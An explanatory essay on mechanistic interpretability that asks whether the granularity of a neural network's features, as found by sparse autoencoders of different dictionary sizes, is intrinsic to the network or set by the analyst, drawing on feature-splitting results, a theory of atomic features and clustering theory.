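# Whether the Granularity of a Neural Network's Features Is Intrinsic or Chosen by the Analyst

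## What features are and how their number comes to depend on a setting

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking it into parts that people can understand. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an *activation*. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces an activation for every token at every layer. Researchers can read these numbers exactly, but they have no agreed set of units for describing them.

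Single neurons, each of which supplies one number in the list, are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore usually work with *features*, which are properties of the input that the network itself represents or computes with, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. The most common hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the more strongly an input has the property, the further its activation lies along that direction.

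*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for the component inside the model that carries it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of component called features: neurons, directions, the units of a trained dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Designers choose how many neurons a layer has, and analysts choose how many units a dictionary has. The dispute is about the properties that the network represents, which nobody specified in advance.

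If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 neurons could hold at most 512 features. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three vectors of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly, so two dimensions can carry three features. This method fails when features occur together. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, exactly as it is when all three are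 absent. Superposition therefore suits *sparse* features, which are absent from most inputs. It also means that the number of features in a layer cannot be worked out from the layer's size.

### The sparse autoencoder and its two settings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train in order to undo superposition. It rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary:

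x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is the amount of that direction in x. The SAE computes these amounts in one step, f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training adjusts the directions and the learned numbers together so as to lower the following loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

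loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, a sparsity penalty, grows with the total amount of all the directions in use, which favours sums with few terms. The coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser sum.

Bricken and colleagues call the units of the dictionary *features*. Shi and colleagues call them *latents*, because the method has to establish whether a latent matches one of the network's own features.

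Before training finds the directions, the analyst chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents, and the sparsity level. The analyst controls sparsity through λ or, in some newer designs, by fixing how many latents may be active at once. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) builds a mathematical theory around nearly the same two quantities, dictionary size and the largest number of features that any input needs.

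Researchers have chosen widely different dictionary sizes. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. With λ set to 5, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a test sample of ten million tokens, which left some 12 million in use. The dictionary size therefore sets an upper limit on the number of working latents, but it does not estimate the number of features in the network.

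Reconstruction quality also doesn't provide a natural point at which to stop adding latents. In the 2023 experiments, replacing the layer's activations with the output of a 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, while a 131,072-latent dictionary preserved 94.5 per cent. An analyst guided by that measure would keep adding latents.

### One latent, then three, then many

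Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries of increasing size on the same layer, holding λ fixed. The clearest example of how the latents changed is base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, and it seemed to be active on every token of such strings. With 4,096, there were three base64 latents, which together were active on about the same tokens. With 16,384, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues used the term *feature splitting* for this replacement of one latent by several more specific ones as the dictionary grows.

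Of the three latents at the middle size, one responds mainly to letters in base64 strings and another mainly to digits. Both raise the probability of almost the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. The paper attributes this to how the text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would have become a single token, so a single-digit token is evidence that the next character is not a digit. The third latent responds to base64 strings that encode plain text. This pattern was not obvious at first, but the latent's strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, provided a clue. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to readable characters, while none of the strongest examples for the other two latents did.

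The split of base64 into three latents is not arbitrary, since the digit latent follows a regularity that helps prediction and the plain-text latent picks up something the researchers had not thought to look for. But the split uses two different criteria. Two of the latents sort tokens by the kind of character, and the third sorts strings by what they encode, so a string can be relevant to the third and to one of the others at once.

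Latents for mathematical and scientific writing in the same series of dictionaries were related in a messier way. Bricken and colleagues linked latents in different dictionaries whenever their activity was similar enough. Latents at one dictionary size both split and merged to form the latents at the next, so the links did not form the tree that simple subdivision would produce, with each fine latent descending from one coarse latent. The similarity threshold was chosen partly to keep the diagram readable, so the exact links depend partly on that choice. The finer latents did differ in the predictions they supported. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

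Splitting also occurs in much larger models. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. Enlarging a dictionary thus divides concepts already covered more finely and adds new ones, and a count of latents mixes the two effects. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual summary that dictionary size indirectly sets the resolution of the concepts found, with a small dictionary yielding punctuation in general and a large one yielding commas. That summary may be too simple, since Peng and colleagues report cases in which a broad latent fades at middle sizes and returns at larger ones.

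### What could be intrinsic

An analyst who trains SAEs on one layer of a trained network, using the same data each time, gets a different list of latents for each choice of dictionary size and sparsity level. The question is whether the network and the data alone determine how finely the layer's activity divides into features. If they do, the granularity is *intrinsic*, and every trained dictionary is a better or worse approximation to a list that already existed. If they do not, the analyst's settings determine the granularity, much as a person who sorts a dataset into clusters first decides how many clusters to have. An intermediate position is that the network supports several granularities and each is real.

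The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) change with its settings, but this does not show whether the granularity of the network's features is intrinsic or chosen by the analyst. The features could stay the same while the latents change, just as a scene stays the same when a better lens produces a sharper photograph. Agreement between dictionaries would not settle the question either, because SAEs that share a loss function may share its biases.

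The number of features, the boundaries between them, and their order from coarse to fine are best considered separately, since the network could determine one without determining another.

An analyst might count one base64 feature in a network, three, or two hundred. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this problem to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a greater length, possibly without limit. The paper reports a test on networks of 64 neurons, trained on a small logical task that puts a known bound on the number of meaningful features. Dictionaries ranged from half the number of neurons to sixteen times that number. With moderate sparsity penalties, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty it kept rising at every size tested, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The count can therefore be stable across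 dictionary sizes if the analyst sets the sparsity penalty in a suitable range. This gives some support to the idea that a network has a definite number of features, but the experimenters could recognise the suitable range because they already knew roughly how many features to expect, which nobody knows for a language model.

Even if an analyst chooses the number of latents, the network might still determine the boundaries between them. With exactly three latents for base64, for example, every sound method might find letters, digits and encoded text. But if many divisions work equally well, the content of a latent would also depend partly on the method.

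Order concerns which features are coarse and which are fine. A network might have no preferred number of features but still have a fixed hierarchy, with "base64" above "digit in base64" whatever level of detail the analyst chooses. The merging that Bricken and colleagues saw is evidence against a strict hierarchy of nested categories, at least among the latents for technical writing. A looser ordering is still possible, and they found that larger dictionaries generally gave more specific latents.

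All of this applies both to what a network represents and to what it computes with, and the two can differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates the units that describe what activations represent from the computations that transform them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The weakest claim is that some method can read the property from the activation better than by guessing. The strongest is that an account in terms of features predicts how the network will behave under changes the account was not fitted to. Simple methods can read many properties of the inputs even from networks with random, untrained weights, so a readable property need not play any part in what a network has learned to do.

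A standard SAE learns from activations alone, and its loss doesn't measure how later layers use them. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe, a standard SAE placed 593 latents around one direction in which activations varied a great deal, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve later activations and the model's output placed two latents there. An analyst could reasonably arrive at very different numbers depending on whether they ask how finely the network represents that direction or how finely it uses it. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues tested use separately by deleting a latent's contribution and checking which predictions got worse. For the latents they examined closely, the effects matched what the latents responded to. This ties those latents to the model's computation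 but leaves open whether a coarser or finer set would also have passed the test.

Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealized set of features. But they also wrote that in some extended theories of superposition, finding the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed, for instance if some features are continuous families that no finite list describes in a unique way. In other theories there is a true number, but missing it does little harm because a smaller dictionary shows the true features at a lower resolution. An analyst might see one base64 latent become three and then many under either kind of theory. A definite point at which the splitting stopped would have favoured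 a true number, but their dictionaries did not reach one. They kept finding new and rarer latents as they enlarged the dictionary, and concluded that they had not exhausted the features of even a one-layer model.

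## The view that a network has a definite set of features

This view starts from Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features. They expected many of these "true features" to form groups with only small angles between their directions. A smaller dictionary would merge the members of a group. On this view, the network has the same base64 features whatever the dictionary's size. The smallest dictionary merged them into a single latent, and the larger ones showed them separately.

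The conjecture explains why related latents point in similar directions. Features for full stops in different contexts should all have roughly the same effect, raising the probability of tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter, so they would involve similar patterns of neuron activity. The conjecture also explains why small dictionaries contain many latents that each respond to one token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern", wherever it occurs. These latents are odd because a network would gain little from such a feature in this layer, since it can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" more directly. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P", each tied to a different context and with different effects on the predictions. The single-token latent had merged these more specific features, which are useful to the network.

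The conjecture does not explain what makes a feature true, or why larger dictionaries should arrive at the true features and not go past them. Peng and colleagues offered explanations for both in October 2026, in their theory of atomic features.

### Atoms and the assumptions behind them

The theory begins with an exact form of the hypothesis that features are directions. For every input x, the activation f(x) is a sum

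f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

in which the directions aᵢ are fixed, the amounts zᵢ(x) are never negative, and at most K of the M amounts differ from zero on any one input. M is the dictionary size and K is the description length.

The directions must also be far enough apart for the amounts to be readable from the sum. If A is the list of directions and Av is the sum that a list of amounts v produces, there must be a fixed γ between 0 and 1 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. If two different descriptions of K terms or fewer gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K terms and add up to zero, which would violate this condition. Each activation therefore has only one description of K terms or fewer.

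Under one more assumption, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary is as economical. Any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly has a description length of at least K. If it has fewer than M directions, its description length is at least 2K. If it matches the original in both size and description length, it differs only in the order of its directions. The atoms are the features in this one dictionary. An atom's meaning need not be simple, and "dog" and "labrador" can both be atoms.

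Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards atoms with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which now takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk. These two words take up as much of the vocabulary as "tree" and "sidewalk" would, and they make the description longer. For almost every choice of atomic directions, a smaller vocabulary makes some descriptions far more than twice as long. Another theorem in the paper shows that in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary one-tenth smaller than the atomic one would need more than 300 directions to describe some inputs.

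The argument depends heavily on the extra assumption, *richness*. Every combination of K atoms must occur among the possible inputs, and the amounts within each combination must vary too freely for any finite list of fixed relations to cover them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and each input has one colour and one shape, both at full strength. Six directions, one for each colour and each shape, describe every input in two terms. Nine directions, one for each pair such as "red square", describe every input in a single term, so the six are not the most economical set by description length. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, the nine directions can no longer describe every input in a single term, because each direction fixes the proportion of colour to shape.

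Without richness, then, a list of combinations can be a viable alternative to the list of atoms. But richness is hard to believe as a literal description of text, because it requires red and blue to occur together and "labrador" to occur without "dog". The theorem shows that the set of atoms is unique if activations have this form and the inputs are rich, but not that any real network has atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could doubt the premise because the conclusion is so strong.

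### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Nobody knows M for a real network, so a theory about dictionaries of exactly the right size would be untestable. The central result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the atoms after the m-th. Now take a dictionary of m latents with description length K, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. It approximately recovers every atom for which

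pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. To recover an atom is to have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the guarantee extends from the commonest atoms to rarer ones.

The proof compares subspaces. The activations that a particular set of K atoms can produce fill a region of a K-dimensional subspace. Even if a small dictionary uses different sets of latents in different parts of that region, one set of K latents must cover a whole ball within it, because the latents are well separated and neighbouring activations therefore need similar sets. Those K latents must then span nearly the same subspace as the atoms. If two sets of atoms share only one atom, their subspaces meet in a line. The subspaces of the matching sets of latents must meet in nearly the same line, which picks out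 a single latent.

This theorem requires the amounts to be well spread out and each atom to appear without any given other atom at least a fixed fraction of the time, but it does not require every combination of atoms to occur. If two atoms always appeared together, no method could separate them.

Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent atom and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is, as "dog" is whenever "labrador" is. A large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the right inputs for all three atoms, but their directions are no longer unique. Subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's and raising the parent's activation to compensate gives the same sum with the same features active. For nested features, then, the theory determines which features there are but only partly determines their directions.

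The theorem guarantees relatively few atoms. If the prevalence of atoms falls with their rank i as i^(−α), with α greater than 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1−1/α). For α = 2 this is the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only ten times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has set the description length to the true K, which, like M, is unknown. Some error in that setting was tolerable in the simulations, but Peng and colleagues still consider a suitable choice important.

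### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is correct, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and large dictionaries should contain both parent latents and their children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They capped the number of active latents per text at 32 for the smallest dictionaries and 128 for the two largest.

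They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and called a latent *persistent* if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron. Matching by activity instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. In the dictionaries of 32,768 latents, only 48.5 and 38.9 per cent were persistent by direction, even though there were only two larger dictionaries to match. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to dictionary size, since a second Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, trained from a different random seed, matched only 87 per cent of the first.

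The threshold is fairly low for a test of atoms. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a latent that blends two atoms could count as a match for either. Peng and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and ran a stricter count that excluded latents with more than one possible match.

The recovery principle also implies that common latents should persist more often than rare ones. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92 per cent of the time. The association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

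Peng and colleagues also compared the SAEs with k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. Raising the number of clusters made all the clusters smaller, but larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added a long tail of narrow ones. This fits the theory, though Peng and colleagues point out that some of the contrast is arithmetic. Each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the average cluster has to shrink as clusters are added, whereas one text can activate many latents.

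The test of the second prediction used dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, gave at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent. Outperforming it is weak evidence, because a modest change in the data can rotate many principal components at once. Stronger evidence is that the matching latents tended to be those that were common in both collections, as the theory requires.

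Peng and colleagues tested for parents and children using categories with known hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of English words, continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it on half of the data and scored that latent on the other half. The average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. No dictionary reliably detected continents from city names until the researchers put each name into a question about its continent.

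The latents for the letter "a" show how a parent latent can return as the dictionary grows. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on 88 to 100 per cent of the words in each of four groups: those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" was still active on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in the other three groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" was active on at least 93 per cent of the words in each group, and the four prefixes also had separate latents.

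Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that combine several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent for these atoms uses a blend that is active for every pet. With two latents, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can represent each atom separately. The limit on active latents also contributed, since the dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 active latents per text. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents.

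Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the true features themselves sit in tight groups, but Peng and colleagues expect such groups to consist of molecules that share a parent, and to spread out once the atoms separate. Among 22 latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 with 32,768 total latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Peng and colleagues infer that the cluster of San Francisco landmarks that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is also made of molecules, and that the sparsity penalty in that work was too high.

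These results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes have a stable core, but weaker evidence that the core consists of atoms. When Peng and colleagues break small-dictionary latents into atoms, they use the latents of their largest dictionary as proxies for the atoms, so the analysis cannot show that those latents are indivisible. Their controls, principal components and k-means, apply other methods to the same data. A harder control would apply the same SAEs to artificial data that resembled the real embeddings but had no atoms. Embeddings of whole texts may also differ from the activations inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a natural next test.

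### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Some properties of a dictionary follow from the loss alone, whatever network it describes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can lower its loss. The paper uses the standard loss, which penalizes the total of the feature activations, but doesn't require a one-step formula to compute those activations.

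For two latents that are each sometimes inactive, one of the conditions limits the angle θ between their directions. If z₂ is the activation of latent 2 and μ₂ is its average, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of (z₂ − μ₂)/μ₂ on inputs where latent 1 is inactive. Suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so z₂ = 0 and the expression equals −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that is active only when another one is.

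The condition favours latents that can each switch off without restricting the range of the others. It also favours mutually exclusive categories, which are stable at any angle if at least half of the inputs belong to none of them. A hierarchy of dogs therefore becomes a list such as "labrador", "poodle" and "any other dog". Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. None broke the condition on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

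This appears to contradict the finding that large dictionaries contain parents and children together, but the two papers measure sparsity differently. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of "dog" and 4 units of "labrador" at right angles. The standard loss penalizes 7 units if two latents represent them separately, but only 5 if a single latent represents the combined direction, so it rewards merging. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents, so a second latent adds no penalty as long as the total stays within the limit. Whether a dictionary keeps a parent latent alongside its children therefore depends on how the analyst measures sparsity. Someone who believes in a definite set of features can argue that a limit on active latents is the better measure, but needs a reason other than that it finds parents.

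The same saving creates a more serious difficulty for the original conjecture. If two latents are active on one datapoint, a new latent pointing at that datapoint can describe it just as accurately with a lower penalty. Dorrell shows that, with no limit on dictionary size, one latent per datapoint is among the best solutions. Splitting can end earlier if many datapoints lie on the same few rays from a central point. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four became active, one for each arm. For data without such a shape, the standard loss gives no reason to expect an unlimited dictionary to settle on a set of true features.

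The atomic theory avoids this outcome by restricting which dictionaries are allowed. They must use description length K, and the condition with γ implies that no two of their directions can have a cosine above 1 − γ², so nearly identical datapoints cannot each have a latent. The idealized set is then the contents of the best dictionary under suitable limits, and the view holds up only if the network, not the analyst, determines which limits are suitable.

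### Recurrence across models

In 2023 the main evidence that features were more than a product of the method was that similar features appeared in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each. For every latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activity was most similar across a sample of text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. They called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, since the two models shared an architecture and a dataset. They also pointed to similar findings in other work, including neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals in models of a different design.

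A feature that appears in two separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If both models represent the same finite set of features, a good method should find similar latents in each. Latents with similar activity also tended to contribute similarly to predictions, once the comparison accounted for which tokens actually came next.

But recurrence does not determine the granularity. Both dictionaries had the same size and the same loss, which would tend to make them divide features at the same granularity. Bricken and colleagues found the single base64 latent of their smallest dictionary so reliably across models that they used it to check whether a training run had worked, yet that latent split in larger dictionaries. A coarse latent can therefore recur as reliably as a fine one. They also allowed that the poorly matched latents might result from different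 splits in the two dictionaries rather than different features in the two models.

Peng and colleagues have since compared models that differ much more. Between the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, each with 131,072 latents, they found about 11,000 one-to-one matches (roughly 8 per cent of each dictionary) with an activity correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (roughly 21 per cent) at 0.5 or more. The shared latents include very specific ones, such as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Two models from different companies evidently share some fine distinctions, but most of the latents at this dictionary size have no close counterpart.

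### Whether a network consists of features at all

A deeper objection is to what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, the idea that a complete list of features, each with a clear meaning, would fully describe the network. Few doubt that networks represent many properties as directions, but this does not show that they represent everything that way.

The objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves appropriately without such a part. Suppose a network picks a legal move for a knight by using an internal chessboard. It must still pick a move on that board, and a second internal board would only raise the same problem again. At some point the network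 must apply the rule without an explicit representation of it. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a deep search favoured it, though perhaps no part of the program represents that reason. If much of a network's knowledge is tacit, circuits are more basic than features, which are by-products of some circuits, and there is no complete set of features to find.

The best reply is to drop the claim to completeness. Even if much of a network's knowledge is tacit, whatever one layer passes to the next has to be present in the activations, and one can ask how finely that content divides. The theory of atomic features requires only this, because it treats the network as a function from inputs to vectors and assumes nothing about how the network computes them. The activations can therefore have a definite set of atoms even if the weights contain tacit rules.

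The reply drops the link to what the network computes with, so an atom that no later layer used would still count as an atom. It also depends on the assumption that an activation's content is a sparse sum of directions, which a critic may deny too. Still, it turns a general doubt into a narrower question that experiments can address.

### What the view predicts

If a network has M atoms, splitting has to end. Once a dictionary contains them all, extra latents should stay inactive, duplicate existing ones or fit noise. Dictionaries trained on different data should also converge on the same list wherever the data covers the same atoms. Splitting would have to end long before there was one latent per datapoint, because the standard loss alone can produce a dictionary that large. If features are like clusters, there is no reason to expect splitting to end, since a cluster can always be divided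 again. If several resolutions are real, each might be stable, but one final dictionary need not contain them all.

Under the theory's assumptions, a dictionary with even one latent fewer than M must also use at least twice as many latents on some inputs to reproduce every activation exactly. Researchers cannot test this directly while real dictionaries leave reconstruction errors, but they can look for the size at which latents stop splitting. In the tests on embedding models, average recovery was still highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents, the two largest sizes, so the experiments have not yet shown where M lies.

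## The view that features are like clusters

On the clustering view, latents would keep splitting however large the dictionary became, because an SAE divides activations much as a clustering method divides a dataset. An analyst can sort a shop's customers into five groups or fifty. The groups reflect real similarities either way, but the analyst chooses how many there are. Likewise, "base64" and "digit in base64" would both describe real regularities in a network's activity, and neither would be the correct level of detail.

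### k-means as a restricted dictionary

k-means, the clustering method that Peng and colleagues compared with SAEs, represents every point in a cluster by the cluster's mean. Given points x₁ to xₙ and a number k, it chooses k centres a₁ to a_k and assigns each point to one of them so as to minimize

error = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − a_γ(i)‖²

where γ(i) is the number of the centre assigned to point i. As Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, points out, one could call the solution "the true clustering", but only after assuming a value for k.

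An SAE rebuilds an activation as x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Suppose that b is zero, that exactly one of the amounts fᵢ(x) differs from zero on any input, that this amount always equals 1, and that the entries dᵢ can have any length. The rebuilt activation is then a single entry from the dictionary, and the best choice is the nearest one. The total reconstruction error is the k-means error, with the dictionary size in place of k. The sparsity penalty makes no difference, because it adds the same amount, λ, for every point. k-means is therefore dictionary learning with one active entry and a fixed coefficient, and choosing a dictionary size generalizes choosing k. (The match is with dictionary learning in general, since an SAE's one-step formula cannot always pick out the nearest entry.)

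Dictionary entries become less like clusters as these restrictions are removed. If the coefficient can vary, an entry covers a ray of points, so inputs that have a property weakly or strongly can share an entry. If several entries can be active together, many more descriptions are possible. Ten clusters give ten descriptions, while ten dictionary entries with three active at a time give 120 combinations, even before the coefficients vary. A new latent, unlike a new cluster, can also be active alongside the old ones, which could explain why broad latents remained in the large dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained.

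As with clusters, adding an entry can never raise the lowest achievable error, because the old solution is still available with the new entry unused. In k-means, the error keeps falling until every distinct point has its own centre. The error alone therefore gives an analyst no reason to stop adding entries, though the analyst can add a penalty for each extra one, as methods based on description length do.

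### Two sets of eight points

Some values of k can be better than others even when the error falls steadily as k increases. Consider two sets of points on a line, one consisting of 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111, and the other of the evenly spaced integers 0 to 7. The lowest k-means error for each set and number of clusters is as follows.

| Clusters (k) | 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0 to 7 |
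|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,202 | 42 |
| 2 | 202 | 10 |
| 3 | 102 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

With one cluster, the mean of the first set is 55.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 20,202. With two clusters, the means are 5.5 and 105.5. With four, each of the eight points is half a unit from the mean of its pair, so the squared distances add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2.

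In both sets the error falls each time k increases. In the first set, adding a second cluster divides the error by 100, a third only halves it, a fourth divides it by 51, and a fifth divides it by 1.3. In the evenly spaced set, adding a second cluster divides the error by 4.2, and none of the next five divides it by more than 2.25. The levels at two and four clusters in the first set come from the spacing of the points, and an analyst who knew nothing about how the points arose would still find them. But because there are two such levels, the set has no single correct number of clusters. Cases like this motivate the view, drawn from renormalization in physics, that several resolutions can be real at once.

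The two sets also differ in where the boundaries fall. The best division of the first set into three clusters keeps the boundary between the two large groups and splits one of them into its pairs. In the evenly spaced set, the best two clusters are 0–3 and 4–7, but every best division into three puts 3 and 4 together in the middle cluster. The first set therefore has a coarse-to-fine order as well as distinct levels, while in the second set even the boundaries depend on k.

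A believer in atomic features could describe the first set differently. Each of its points is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 10 and 100, so a dictionary with these three entries, each either absent or present with coefficient 1, describes all eight points exactly. k-means needs eight clusters to do the same. If the analyst adds the entries one at a time, starting with 100 and adjusting the constant b to suit, the errors are 202, 2 and 0, just as for two, four and eight clusters. On this account the two intermediate levels are unfinished versions of one complete dictionary. But the numbers 1, 2 and 4 do the same for the points 0 to 7, so a short and exact dictionary can exist even where the data have no visible groups. (Both dictionaries depend on the fixed coefficient. With a free coefficient, a single entry could produce every point on the line.)

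### Three conditions that no method can meet together

An analyst might hope for a method that looks at the data and works out the resolution for itself. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can satisfy three conditions that each look reasonable. A clustering method here is any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a partition, which is a division of the points into groups that do not overlap. The conditions are:

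- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition, so the choice between metres and feet makes no difference.
- *Richness.* For every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency.* If points in the same group move closer together, and points in different groups move further apart, the partition does not change.

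The eight points show why the conditions conflict. Richness requires the method to return the two large groups for some distances and the four pairs for others. An analyst can start from the distances that give two groups, move the members of each pair very close together, bring the pairs within each group fairly close, and move the groups far apart. Every distance within a group has shrunk and every distance between groups has grown, so by consistency the method still returns two groups. But the analyst could reach the same arrangement from the distances that give four pairs, by first shrinking them all by a common factor, which leaves the result unchanged under scale invariance, and then pulling each pair together and pushing the pairs apart. By consistency the method must now return four pairs, but it cannot return both answers for the same arrangement.

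The conflict is thus about granularity. A method that satisfies scale invariance and consistency can never return a partition for one set of distances and a subdivision of that partition for another, but richness requires it to do so.

The conflict disappears if the analyst fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance, because no partition into k clusters subdivides another. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) keeps scale invariance and consistency but requires only that the method can return every partition into k clusters. Only *single linkage*, which repeatedly joins the two nearest clusters until k remain, satisfies these three conditions and a fourth. This reply leaves much of the clustering view intact, because it makes the conditions compatible by having the analyst set the resolution.

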